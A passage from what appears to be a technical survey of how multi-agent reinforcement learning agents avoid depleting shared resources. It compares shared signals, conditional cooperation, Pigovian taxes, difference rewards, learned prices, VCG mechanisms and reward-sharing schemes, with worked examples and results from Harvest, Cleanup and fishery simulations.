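| 16 | 0.5 | 240 | 496 | 70 | 154 |
| 32 | 0.7 | 71 | 500 | 34 | 197 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 22 | 67 | 62 | 80 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 53 | 500 | 101 | 1,517 |
| 64 | 1.0 | 500 | 500 | 297 | 5,351 |

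Agents with the signal often fished to the end of the episode where agents without it rapidly depleted the stock. On average across group sizes, the signal widened by 46% the range of fish supplies at which agents avoided depletion. It also helped where the fish survived without it, as in the last row, because a larger stock yields more fish for the same effort.

Total reward rose by 258% on average with the signal, but much of this increase comes from a few settings where agents without the signal earned almost nothing. Pairs of agents sometimes earned slightly less with it, and at the two lowest fish supplies every group depleted the stock with or without it.

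The agents used the signal to take turns. In one group of four, two agents fished on odd signal values and the other two on even values. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. A pair given three signal values fished alternately on two of them and rested on the third, which gave the stock time to recover. The number of signal values didn't need to match the number of agents. With 32 agents, signals of 16 to 48 values all raised total reward substantially. The agents shared the catch almost equally with or without the signal.

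The signal does not supply the missing term, so an agent could still gain by fishing out of turn. The experiment gives limited evidence on whether the agents would eventually have learned to do so. Training lasted at most 5,000 episodes and stopped early once a group had kept fishing almost to the end of each of 200 consecutive episodes, with stable rewards. Perolat and colleagues' agents kept their apple supply healthy for about 900 episodes before it collapsed, so a stable period can end when agents become better harvesters. The result also depended on the learning algorithm. With DDPG, another method for choosing continuous actions, the researchers found no sustainable policies, with or without the signal.

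A later paper on the same kind of fishery, *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), did change what agents earn, by adding a policymaker that learns to set fish prices.

### Judging a partner by one's own rewards

A shared signal helps agents take turns, but it gives an agent no way to respond to a partner that takes too much. Peysakhovich and Lerer's method, consequentialist conditional cooperation, lets an agent respond without seeing what its partner does. The agent cooperates while its own rewards are about as high as they would be with a cooperative partner, and otherwise acts selfishly.

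The researchers first train two policies. For the selfish policy, each agent learns from its own reward. For the cooperative policy, each agent learns from the sum of its own and its partner's rewards. During play, the agent compares its average reward so far with a threshold,

$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}.$$

Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the agent's long-run average reward when both agents cooperate, and $\rho_{CD}$ is its average when it cooperates with a selfish partner. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. If these averages were 0.30 and 0.10 per step and $\alpha$ were 0.05, the threshold would be 0.29. An agent averaging less than that would switch to the selfish policy until its average recovered. Training the cooperative policy requires access to the partner's rewards, but after training the agent needs only its own rewards to judge its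 partner.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that if the agent's partner always cooperates, both agents' average rewards approach those of full cooperation in the long run. They also prove that, in the long run, a partner that keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold earns no more than it would if both were selfish, which is less than it would earn through cooperation.

In their fishing game, the two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and each sees only its own side. A young fish is worth 1, but if an agent lets it swim across, it matures and is worth 3 to the partner. Cooperation means leaving young fish alone. For short games, the researchers set the threshold by simulating many games, allowing for some bad luck. In 22 matchups with purely cooperative and purely selfish partners, the conditional agents kept cooperating with the cooperators and quickly stopped the selfish partners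 from fully exploiting them.

Noisy rewards can make the method fail, as experiments with two versions of the video game Pong showed. In the first, a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2. In the riskier version, the other player loses 20, but only with probability 0.1. The average loss is the same, but after a selfish partner has scored five times, there is still a 59% chance that the agent has lost nothing.

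In the ordinary game, a partner facing the conditional agent earned 3.3 points more by cooperating than by acting selfishly. In 1,000-step games with the risky rule, the partner earned 5.7 points more by acting selfishly. With a more computationally demanding method, which predicts the consequences of the partner's actions, the partner still earned 2.5 points more by cooperating. This method doesn't have to wait for losses to occur, but it must be able to see what the partner does.

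More fundamentally, depletion can invalidate the long-run guarantees, which require that an agent's average reward eventually does not depend on where the game starts. The lake meets this condition if new fish keep appearing however many the agents catch, but Harvest does not, because agents on a bare map earn nothing for the rest of the episode whatever they do. An agent there that mistakes bad luck for overuse and switches to selfish harvesting may strip a patch permanently. With more than two agents, it also cannot tell from its own rewards which of the others took too much, so its response would also hurt those that had held back.

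## Charging each agent for the harm it does to others

An agent's own reward doesn't include the losses it causes other agents, but a planner with more information could calculate those losses and deduct them from the agent's reward. Economists call such a deduction a Pigovian tax, after Arthur Pigou. It charges whoever profits from an activity an amount equal to the damage the activity does to others. A carbon tax, the standard example, makes emitters pay for damage that market prices leave out.

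### The right charge for an apple

With seven agents in the orchard, eating the apple that would have led to three future apples gives the taker a net gain of 0.57 apples but leaves the group with a net loss of 2. The other six agents each lose 3/7 of an apple, a total of 18/7, or about 2.57. If a planner charges the taker this amount, the taker's net gain becomes 0.57 − 2.57 = −2, which equals the group's loss, so a selfish agent leaves the apple on the tree.

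More generally, if eating an apple costs a group of $n$ agents $c$ future apples, the right charge is $c(n-1)/n$, and the taker's net gain is

$$\left(1 - \frac{c}{n}\right) - \frac{c(n-1)}{n} = 1 - c.$$

Group size has dropped out. An agent in a group of any size now faces the same decision as an agent that has the orchard to itself. For seven agents, the charge works out as follows:

| Future apples lost | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
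|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taker's net gain without the charge | 1 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| Charge | 0 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 2.57 | 8.57 |
| Taker's net gain with the charge | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 | −9 |

Agents can still profit from apples in thick patches, where eating does little damage. A flat charge of 2.57 per apple would also protect the trees, but it would leave the agents no reason to eat anything. The planner therefore has to know how much damage eating each apple does.

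Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, write that a Pigovian tax requires a central authority that can price the harm fairly accurately and the power to make agents pay. They contrast it with cap-and-trade, in which the authority issues a fixed number of permits and trading among the agents sets their price. But someone still has to choose the cap, and Danassis and colleagues note that attempts to set and enforce catch limits in real fisheries have often failed to prevent overfishing.

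### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

A planner can calculate the charge by comparing two versions of events. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this idea in the theory of collectives, which they set out in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. Their difference reward gives agent $i$ the group's welfare with its actual action, minus the group's welfare with some default action:

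$$D^i = W(a_i, a_{-i}) - W(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

Here $W$ is group welfare, $a_i$ is the agent's action, $a_{-i}$ is everyone else's actions, and $c_i$ is a default action, such as standing still. If the default is to leave the apple, eating it earns the agent 1 − 3 = −2, the same as under the Pigovian tax.

The second term does not contain $a_i$, so the agent can't affect it. If the agent switches from $a_i$ to another action $b_i$, its difference reward changes by

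$$W(b_i, a_{-i}) - W(a_i, a_{-i}),$$

which is also the change in group welfare. Any action that raises one therefore raises the other. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* uses the term "factored" for systems with this property. The choice of default changes how much the agent receives but not which action is best.

Giving every agent the group's total reward would also align its interests with the group's, but the subtraction in the difference reward makes learning easier. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that it removes much of the variation that other agents cause. Suppose the others' harvest typically varies by 12 apples from one episode to the next. An agent that receives the group's total would need hundreds of episodes to detect that one of its habits reduces the group's harvest by 2 apples. In the difference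 reward, the others' harvest appears in both terms and largely cancels. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a variant that is even easier to learn from but harder to calculate, because it subtracts the group's average reward over the agent's possible actions instead of its reward under a single default action.

*Multi-Agent Credit Assignment in Stochastic Resource Management Games* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) compared several kinds of reward in two games, one of which has a shared resource that agents can over-exploit. Agents with suitably shaped rewards came close to the best possible result. Agents that learned from their private rewards or from the group's total reward without shaping did worse.

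Mannion and colleagues also tested a popular alternative, potential-based shaping, which gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the agent's reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Its appeal is that other bonuses can backfire if they are badly designed. In one well-known case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles to collect a bonus. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it leaves a game's set of equilibria unchanged. For the same reason, it cannot resolve a social dilemma when added to private rewards, because if stripping the orchard is an equilibrium for selfish agents, it remains one.

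To compute the difference reward, the planner must know every agent's rewards and actions and predict what would have happened if an agent had taken the default action instead. In a one-step game, this prediction takes a single calculation. In Harvest, the planner would have to restart the game from the same state with one action changed and run it to the end of the episode, including the other agents' reactions. For seven agents and 1,000 steps, that is 7,000 reruns per episode. These reruns are possible in a simulator but not in a real fishery.

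### LOPT: a planner that learns the tax

Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax, or LOPT, avoids the reruns by having a central planner learn tax rates through trial and error. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, measure an agent's externality as

$$E^i = Q^*(s, \mathbf{a}^*) - Q(s, \mathbf{a}^*_{-i}, a_i).$$

The first term is the group's long-run welfare when everyone takes the best joint action $\mathbf{a}^*$. The second is its welfare when agent $i$ takes $a_i$ instead and the others still follow $\mathbf{a}^*$. $E^i$ is therefore zero for the best action and positive for anything worse, including a failure to help.

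The published equations then set the social term equal to $E^i$ and add it to the agent's reward, but they should subtract it, making the reward $r^i - E^i$. Eating the apple that costs three makes $E^i$ equal to 2, so adding it would reward the damage by raising the taker's gain from 0.57 to 2.57. The rest of the paper treats the term as a charge. The tax formula begins with a minus sign, and the second proof requires the tax to make selfish actions unprofitable.

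Even with the sign corrected, the charge is slightly too small. $Q$ includes agent $i$'s own return, so $E^i$ is the group's net loss of 2, not the 2.57 that the others lose. The agent's own gain then counts twice, once in its reward and once as a reduction in the charge. With seven agents, this would still make it profitable to eat an apple that costs the group anywhere from 1 to 1.75 future apples. These errors do not undermine the experiments, because the planner never calculates $E^i$. At each step, training works as follows:

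1. The agents act and receive their environment rewards.
2. The planner observes the full state of the game and everyone's actions and rewards. It also sees the balance of a "bank" that holds unspent taxes.
3. It chooses a tax rate $\theta_i$ and an allowance rate $\delta_i$ for each agent, and the share of the bank to pay out.
4. Each agent pays its tax, receives its allowance and learns from what is left.
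5. The planner learns from the sum of all the environment rewards.

Leaving out the bank, agent $i$'s social term is

$$F^i = -\theta_i r^i + \delta_i \sum_j \theta_j r^j.$$

If an agent taxed at 40% eats an apple, for example, the planner collects 0.4. An agent with an allowance rate of 0.9 then receives 0.36, even if it earned nothing. To keep taxes and allowances in balance, the planner's training objective includes a penalty based on the absolute value of all net payments over the episode.

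The tax is a percentage of the agent's immediate reward, so charging the full 2.57 on an apple worth 1 would require a rate of 257%. In the Escape Room experiments, the planner's network could not set a rate above 100%. But a lower rate can still change the agent's decision. The agent already bears 0.43 of the future loss, so any rate above 57% makes taking this apple unprofitable, provided the planner doesn't also tax the later apples.

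Hua and colleagues prove that some set of tax and allowance rates reproduces the ideal tax exactly, if the other agents' best actions are treated as a fixed part of the environment and taxes fall only on steps where the agent's reward is not zero. They also prove that a planner that maximises group welfare will arrive at taxes "qualitatively equivalent" to the ideal ones. They argue by contradiction that if a harmful action still benefited the agent after tax, a better tax policy would exist, so the planner could not have been maximising welfare. This second proof shows that the taxes deter harmful actions, but not that they equal the harm. It also assumes that the agents do not influence one another, although how the others respond to a spared apple is a large part of the problem in a depleting orchard. Nor does it show that a planner learning alongside the agents will find the maximum.

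In Escape Room, one of two games used in the experiments, an agent that opens the door earns 10, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. Selfish agents stay where they are or wait at the door. LOPT learned to tax the agent that escaped and reward those at the lever, and the group reached the best possible result in a single step, with both two and three agents. Agents that learned to reward one another directly came close, but their results were less stable.

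In Cleanup, LOPT came close to the best possible group reward with two agents on both a small and a larger map, while several rival methods did much worse on the larger one. With five agents, it also outperformed the three methods it was compared with. In one five-agent episode, one agent only cleaned, two only harvested and two did both. LOPT taxed the harvesters heavily and gave the cleaner large allowances.

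The taxes on harvesters in effect rewarded the cleaners, since the harvesters' only fault was not cleaning. Hua and colleagues instead describe the harvesters as paying for negative externalities. They did not test LOPT in Harvest, where a tax would have to limit overharvesting.

### Prices in a fish market

Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues tested a planner on fish stocks that can run out. Eight harvesters fished four stocks and sold their catch to buyers whose budgets and preferences varied at random. Each harvester knew only the latest prices and its own previous effort and revenue. The planner learned to set the prices. It observed the stocks, the total effort on each and the buyers' budgets. In some tests, it had only rough estimates of how much the buyers valued fish from each stock.

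The policymaker's reward combined the harvesters' income, the buyers' welfare, fairness and the condition of the most depleted stock. The researchers compared the policymaker's prices with market equilibrium prices, at which buyers spend their whole budgets and all the fish are sold. The table gives averages over eight training runs. The welfare figures are changes from the market outcome when fish were more plentiful.

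| | Market prices | Learned prices, all goals weighted equally | Learned prices, stock only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock below its natural level, plentiful fish | 34% | 28.5% | 26% |
| Stock below its natural level, scarce fish | 97.3% | 82.1% | 63.3% |
| Episodes ending in depletion, scarce fish | 9.79% | 4.59% | 2.24% |
| Harvesters' welfare | – | −7.4% | −31.4% |
| Buyers' welfare | – | −7.0% | +1.2% |

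Learned prices roughly halved the frequency of depletion but left each side of the market about 7% worse off. When the policymaker cared only about the stock, the harvesters bore the loss. Even then, the stock in the scarce fishery was still 63.3% below its natural level.

The learned prices also differed from market prices by an average of 170% to 437%, depending on the fish. Danassis and colleagues therefore trained another policymaker with a penalty for departing from market prices, which reduced the gap to 17–20%. Their detailed results show that this gave up nearly all of the conservation benefit, since the stock ended 33.6% below its natural level, almost as low as under market prices. This contradicts their claim that such a realistic "nudge" doesn't significantly affect the other goals.

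It matters that the policymaker's reward includes the stock as a separate goal, because a Pigovian tax makes each agent act in the interest of the group, and the group may profit from running the stock down. The researchers prove that even a single owner with no rivals should fish at full effort throughout if buyers' early budgets are large enough compared with their later ones. In their five-year example, the proof's condition is met only if the first month's budget is more than 47 times that of any later month. That is extreme, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so smaller differences might also lead to depletion.

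### Dividing the yield

A planner can also influence behaviour by deciding who gets the resource. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) describes a planner that learned to divide a common pool among four players. It trained on simulations of human players before it was used with real people. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) extended the idea to networks of 50 simulated people in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*.

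Each person in the network has a local pool, and cooperators contribute to their own pool and those of their neighbours. The pools grow, and the planner divides each one among its members. Anyone whose resources fall too low can no longer contribute, which creates a poverty trap. People tend to copy neighbours who are doing better, rather than learn by reinforcement learning.

Two simple rules failed. Equal shares gave people no reason to contribute, and both cooperation and resources fell almost to zero. Shares in proportion to contributions kept about half the people cooperating, but those who had stopped contributing received nothing and could not start contributing again. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 under perfect equality, rose to about 0.65. On networks with a few highly connected people, the learned planner brought cooperation close to 100% with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3,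 although it was rewarded only for the average level of resources.

The planner was hard to train. It failed in all eight runs when it had no simple rules to imitate at first, but succeeded in seven of eight when it started by imitating three such rules. It was also less reliable on new networks over longer periods, where cooperation sometimes declined and inequality rose.

Oin and colleagues then approximated the planner with a simpler rule that mixes equal shares, proportional shares and leaving the pool with the person at its centre. The mixture depends on how well connected that person is and on how much the pool's members own. This rule kept cooperation high on all four types of network, including new ones. The planner observed the whole network, whereas the rule uses only information from the local pool and the central person's rank by number of connections.

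These planners do not charge anyone for a specific harm, and the people in the network game damage the resource by withholding contributions, not by taking too much, so the results are only indirect evidence about overharvesting. They do suggest that a learned planner can be used to find a rule that others could apply without the planner.

### Asking the agents what they would lose

All these planners need to know how an action affects people's welfare. If only the agents know what they stand to lose, the planner has to ask them, and they may lie. Ng and colleagues propose the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a method from economics that makes honesty the best policy. Each agent $i$ reports a value $v_i(a)$ for every possible outcome $a$. The mechanism selects the outcome $a^*$ with the highest total and charges each agent

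$$p_i = \max_b V_{-i}(b) - V_{-i}(a^*),$$

where $V_{-i}(a)$ is the total value that the other agents report for outcome $a$. The charge is the best total the others could have had if agent $i$'s wishes had not counted, minus the total they actually get.

Suppose one of the seven agents is hungry, so that the apple is worth 4 to it instead of 1. Eating the apple loses the group 3 in total, or about 0.43 per agent. The hungry agent's net gain is 4 − 0.43 = 3.57, and the other six together lose 2.57. The total is +1, so the mechanism lets the agent eat and charges it 2.57, which is the same as the Pigovian tax but doesn't require the planner to estimate the harm.

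An agent does not gain by lying here. If the apple is worth only 1 to the agent but it claims 4, it gets the apple, pays 2.57 and ends up 2 worse off. The other agents cannot gain by exaggerating their losses either. If one of them reports a loss of 2 instead of 0.43, the total turns negative and the apple stays on the tree. The remaining six would have been 1.43 better off with the apple eaten, so the exaggerator has to pay 1.43 to avoid a loss of 0.43.

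Ng and colleagues apply this at every step of a long game, and each agent's report covers its future rewards and payments. Reporting honestly is then an agent's best choice if all the others do the same. This result assumes that the agents know exactly how the environment works, although the survey also discusses agents that have to learn it.

That assumption is a serious weakness when a resource depletes slowly, because the mechanism can reveal only the losses that agents know about. Ng and colleagues give the example of a treasure at the end of a tunnel, 100 steps away. An agent that plans only 50 steps ahead honestly reports that entering the tunnel is worth nothing. Similarly, an agent that hasn't learned that the orchard can collapse will honestly report no harm when a neighbour takes the last apple.

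The mechanism also requires a lot of computation. Five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 joint actions, and each agent has to value all of them at every step. The survey describes a version that adds randomness to the choice of outcome to protect the agents' privacy, but the agents still have to send their valuations to the mechanism.

### Is a planner compatible with decentralization?

The main objection to these methods is that they move the problem to a planner that has information the agents lack. Decentralized learning is useful where no one can observe the whole resource or everyone's rewards. Hua and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and leave a decentralized version of LOPT to future work.

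Defenders of this approach can reply that the agents need to know only the price. The fish market supports this, because its harvesters never saw the stock, the buyers or one another, yet the prices changed how much they fished. The policymaker needed only the total effort on each stock, so its network doesn't have to grow as more harvesters join. A version with twelve harvesters gave similar results. The agents also no longer need the planner once they stop learning.

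The charges a planner needs depend on the resource. In the fishery, catching a fish of a given kind does the same damage whoever catches it, so one public price per stock can be enough. In Harvest, the damage varies from apple to apple, so the planner would need a different charge for each apple and would have to see who ate it, which means monitoring every agent and the entire map.

| Method | What the planner needs | What it sends to each agent |
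|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | Everyone's actions and rewards, and a simulator | A personal reward |
| LOPT | The full state, and everyone's actions and rewards | A personal tax or allowance |
| Learned prices | Stocks, total effort and information about buyers | Public prices |
| VCG mechanism | Every agent's reported values for every joint action | An action to take and a personal payment |

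The VCG mechanism is only partly decentralized. Each agent keeps its own information until it reports, but the mechanism then determines everyone's actions. With a public price, agents choose their own actions.

Collecting the charge is another obstacle. In a simulation, the planner can change each agent's reward directly. In a real deployment, the agents may belong to competing owners, who can ignore the charge unless the planner has the power to collect it.

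## Giving agents a share in each other's rewards

A Pigovian tax requires someone to calculate the harm and collect the charge. Sharing rewards avoids that calculation. If each agent receives part of what the others earn, an agent that takes the last apple in a patch will later lose reward because the others harvest less, and it can learn from that loss.

### Counting a partner's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, train an agent on a weighted sum of its own reward $R_i$ and its partner's reward $R_j$:

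$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j.$$

The social term is therefore $\alpha(R_j - R_i)$. The agent optimizes only its own reward when $\alpha = 0$, weights both rewards equally when $\alpha = 0.5$, and optimizes only its partner's reward when $\alpha = 1$.

In the Stag Hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which works only if both hunt, and foraging alone. Hunting together pays each player 2, and foraging always pays 1. Suppose hunting alone pays −4 and a player expects its partner to hunt with probability $p$. A selfish player hunts if $2p - 4(1-p) > 1$, so $p$ must be above 0.83. A player with $\alpha = 0.5$ values hunting alone and leaving its partner to hunt alone equally, at (−4 + 1)/2 = −1.5. This player hunts if $2p - 1.5(1-p) > -1.5p + (1-p)$, so $p$ only has to be above 0.42.

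Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that one sufficiently prosocial player is enough to lead both players to hunt the stag. In their simulations of this simple game, making one player prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. But one prosocial player made little difference in a grid version where the stag moved towards the nearest player. Larger groups were harder to influence. When five players were connected in a star, a prosocial player at the centre made a big difference, but one prosocial player had little effect when all the players were connected to each other. In a game where the least effort in the group determined the result, even five prosocial players coordinated poorly.

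A Stag Hunt is easier than most social dilemmas because no agent gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Schelling diagrams for Harvest differ on whether the game has this property. If defecting always earns an agent more reward, as in Willis and colleagues' diagram, a lone prosocial agent mostly leaves apples for others to take. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of such exploitation and also point out that including the partner's reward adds noise, which slows learning when an agent has little influence on that reward.

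They mostly consider values of $\alpha$ up to 0.5. An agent with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives up an apple only if its partner gains at least one. With a higher $\alpha$, it may give up more apples than its partner gains, which lowers the pair's total.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists describe a person's propensity to divide resources between themselves and others as their social value orientation (SVO), a concept that Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, apply to learning agents. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle. If agent $i$ earns $r_i$ and the others earn $\bar r_{-i}$ on average, the reward angle is

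$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right).$$

An agent that earns 4 while the others average 3 has a reward angle of 37°. The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if it earns the same as the others' average and 90° if it gets nothing. Each agent has a target angle $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ and learns from

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta\right|,$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the social term. This is not quite a weighted sum of rewards, because the penalty depends on how the group divides its rewards and not on how large they are. Five agents with one apple each meet a 45° target as well as five agents with a hundred each.

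McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches that die when they lose their last apple. The agents played in groups of five. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average.

| Target angles in the population | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 |
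| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

Agents with a 45° target divided the apples almost equally but collected few of them, probably because equally low rewards satisfied the social term. Altruists collected far more apples in total, but a small minority ate most of them. Each altruist is rewarded when the others earn rewards, but they can't all leave the apples to others, because an apple yields a reward only when an agent eats it. A few agents specialised in eating, while most held back and earned almost nothing.

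Mixed populations avoided much of this inequality. Their median return was 27.8, compared with 15.8 for uniform populations, although the uniform figure combines selfish, 45° and altruistic populations. In one successful mixed population, agents with higher target angles ate fewer last apples and kept further away from others, so the altruistic members still bore more of the burden of restraint.

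*SocialJax* repeated the test in its open orchard. Collective return was 80 with a target of 0°, 68 at 45°, 238 at 67.5° and 255 at 90°. When every agent instead received the group's total reward, collective return was much higher, at 420, though only 24 apples remained on the map, compared with about 38 at 90°. The altruistic agents at 90° left apples for others to eat, and many of these went to waste. A large remaining stock can therefore mean that agents are harvesting too little.

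### Exchanging a fixed share

In reward exchange, each of $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent $i$ ends up with

$$R'_i = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j.$$

The agents only redistribute rewards among themselves, so the group's total stays the same. They are selfish when $s = 1$, and when $s = 1/n$ they all receive the same amount, called a team reward or common reward.

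In the orchard with seven agents, eating the apple that costs three future apples gives the taker a net gain of 4/7 and costs each of the other six agents 3/7. After the exchange, the taker's net gain is

$$s \cdot \frac{4}{7} - \frac{1-s}{6}\cdot 6 \cdot \frac{3}{7} = s - \frac{3}{7}.$$

An agent therefore leaves the apple alone if $s$ is below 3/7, or about 0.43. Exchange reduces the agent's immediate gain from 1 to $s$, because the agent gives part of the apple away. The agent's share of the future loss is 3/7 with or without exchange.

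More generally, if taking an apple deprives the group of $c$ future apples, the taker's net gain is $s - c/n$. The table shows the share $s$ below which an agent in a group of seven would leave the apple.

| Future apples lost | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent spares the apple if $s$ is below | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1 |

Exchanging a moderate share of rewards protects only the most valuable apples. Larger groups also have to share more. For an apple whose harvest causes a loss of three, the threshold on how much of its own reward an agent can keep is 0.25 with twelve agents and 0.1 with thirty.

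Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, define a game's self-interest level as the largest $s$ at which every agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. A high level means a little sharing is enough to make agents prefer cooperation. They calculate this level exactly for simple games in which each player makes a single choice. In Harvest, researchers have to estimate it by training agents, as they do with Schelling diagrams.

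### How much sharing the orchard needed

Willis and colleagues found that groups of five or more agents exhausted the orchard in Commons Harvest, then used the same seven-agent groups to test reward exchange. They lowered $s$ in steps and trained the agents for another 9,000 episodes at each step, with five random seeds. They deliberately made the test hard by starting with agents that had already learned to strip the orchard. If even these agents changed their behaviour, cooperation was probably not just a result of how training began.

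| Share kept, $s$ | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average collective return | 208 | 295 | 540 | 510 | 524 |
| Standard deviation across seeds | 231 | 171 | 45 | 48 | 30 |

All five seeds had recovered by $s = 0.29$. Willis and colleagues looked for the largest $s$ whose average return was not statistically worse than the best, which placed the self-interest level between 0.29 and 0.33. At $s = 0.29$, an agent still values an apple it eats 2.5 times as much as one another agent eats. The researchers acknowledge that the exact threshold is uncertain with only five seeds.

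The agents needed more sharing than the worked example would predict. If the only reason groups of five failed where groups of four succeeded was that each agent bore a smaller share of the loss, then taking the crucial apple would lose the group between four and five future apples. Seven agents should then have held back once $s$ fell below about 0.57, but $s$ had to fall to about 0.29, which in the same formula corresponds to a loss of about two apples.

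The difference may come partly from crowding and partly from starting with agents that had learned to overharvest. Agents that had first learned to manage the orchard alone failed as a group without exchange. With exchange, they learned to cooperate even when $s$ was slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly.

Even the successful groups collected less than one agent could by itself. With a team reward, all seven agents would have received more reward if one had harvested as it did when alone while the other six stayed out of the way.

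In Clean Up, the seven-agent version of Cleanup, collective return rose from 3,646 at $s = 0.33$ to 4,173 at 0.29 and 4,613 at 0.25. The estimated self-interest level was between 0.25 and 0.29. In one recorded group, three agents had been cleaning until apples appeared, then leaving to eat them. After training with reward exchange, one of the three cleaned full-time, eating no apples but receiving a share of the other agents' rewards.

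A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Five agents choose among mushrooms, including red ones that give a reward of 1 to the eater, green ones that give 2 divided among everyone, and blue ones that give 3 divided among the others. Exchanging rewards slightly reduced the total reward.

Willis and colleagues found that green mushrooms are the better choice even for a selfish agent, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms benefits later, when other agents eat green ones too. Agents that trained in a full group from the start didn't learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms, while agents that trained in gradually growing groups did learn it. Selfish agents can therefore do poorly because they fail to learn, not because their interests conflict.

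### Why sharing everything can backfire

A team reward aligns every agent's interests with the group's, but it is hard to learn from because it varies with the other agents' harvests. With a team reward, an agent's own apple adds as much to its reward as anyone else's, while at $s = 0.29$ it adds 2.5 times as much as another agent's. If the other agents' harvests were the only source of noise, an agent would need about six times as many episodes ($2.5^2$) with the team reward as at $s = 0.29$ to detect the same change in its own harvest.

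With a team reward, an agent may also learn to stay idle, because it receives the same reward as the others even when only they produce it. Researchers call this the lazy agent problem. When Willis and colleagues started their test from single-agent policies, agents did best at the self-interest level rather than with a team reward. They suggest that both problems explain this result, but they did not measure either one directly.

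*SocialJax* provides stronger evidence that sharing rewards does harm in Clean Up, but suggests that it helps in the open orchard. The paper varied the weight that an agent gives to another agent's reward relative to its own, from 0 (selfish) to 1 (team reward). The table gives average collective returns.

| Weight on another's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
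| Harvest, apples in two rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

In Clean Up, a team reward produced little more than half the return of the best partial exchange. In the open Harvest map, return kept rising as agents shared more of their rewards, and it was highest with a team reward. *SocialJax* attributes the difference between the two Harvest maps to the walls, since agents find it harder to hold back from harvesting when no walls separate them.

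Idle agents may also do less damage in Harvest than in Clean Up, where they leave the river dirty. In Harvest, they only leave more apples on the trees, and other agents can eat these or let them spread.

The conflict with Willis and colleagues' result is smaller than it looks. For seven agents, a weight of 0.5 corresponds to $s = 0.25$, and both experiments found a large improvement at around this level. *SocialJax* concludes that the open orchard needs a team reward because its criterion is the smallest weight that achieves 95% of the best return. A weight of 0.75 achieved 94% (393 against 420), and the difference is within the variation between runs. The two orchards also differ in how their apples grow, so one threshold need not fit both.

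### Letting agents choose the weights

So far, the researchers chose the weights. SA-IGA, an algorithm from 2018, instead lets an agent adapt its social weight while it learns.

In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), each agent learns how to divide its own reward among the group. If $A_{ji}$ is the share that agent $j$ gives to agent $i$, then agent $i$ learns from

$$\tilde r_i = \sum_j A_{ji}\, r_j.$$

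Each agent divides its reward into shares that add up to 1, so sharing doesn't change the group's total reward. At first, an agent keeps 99% of its reward. It then tries small random changes to the shares, each for several training steps. If its return after sharing gets worse, it adjusts the shares in the opposite direction. If its return improves, it leaves the shares as they are.

Gemp and colleagues derive this rule from the price of anarchy, which is the total loss in a game's worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. In one of their examples, four drivers each take 65 minutes to get to work until a new shortcut opens. Each driver can then save time by using it, but when all four do, the journey takes 80 minutes. The price of anarchy is 80/65, or about 1.2. Drivers that learned to share their losses came close to the best possible travel time.

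D3C also raised the collective return in HarvestPatch, but only slowly. In a five-agent version of Cleanup, agents using D3C took turns cleaning and eating apples, and all earned some reward from the environment, whereas with a team reward, three agents always ate apples while the other two cleaned and earned nothing from the environment. But in a two-player coin-collecting game, the agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins for a while, and then cooperated again.

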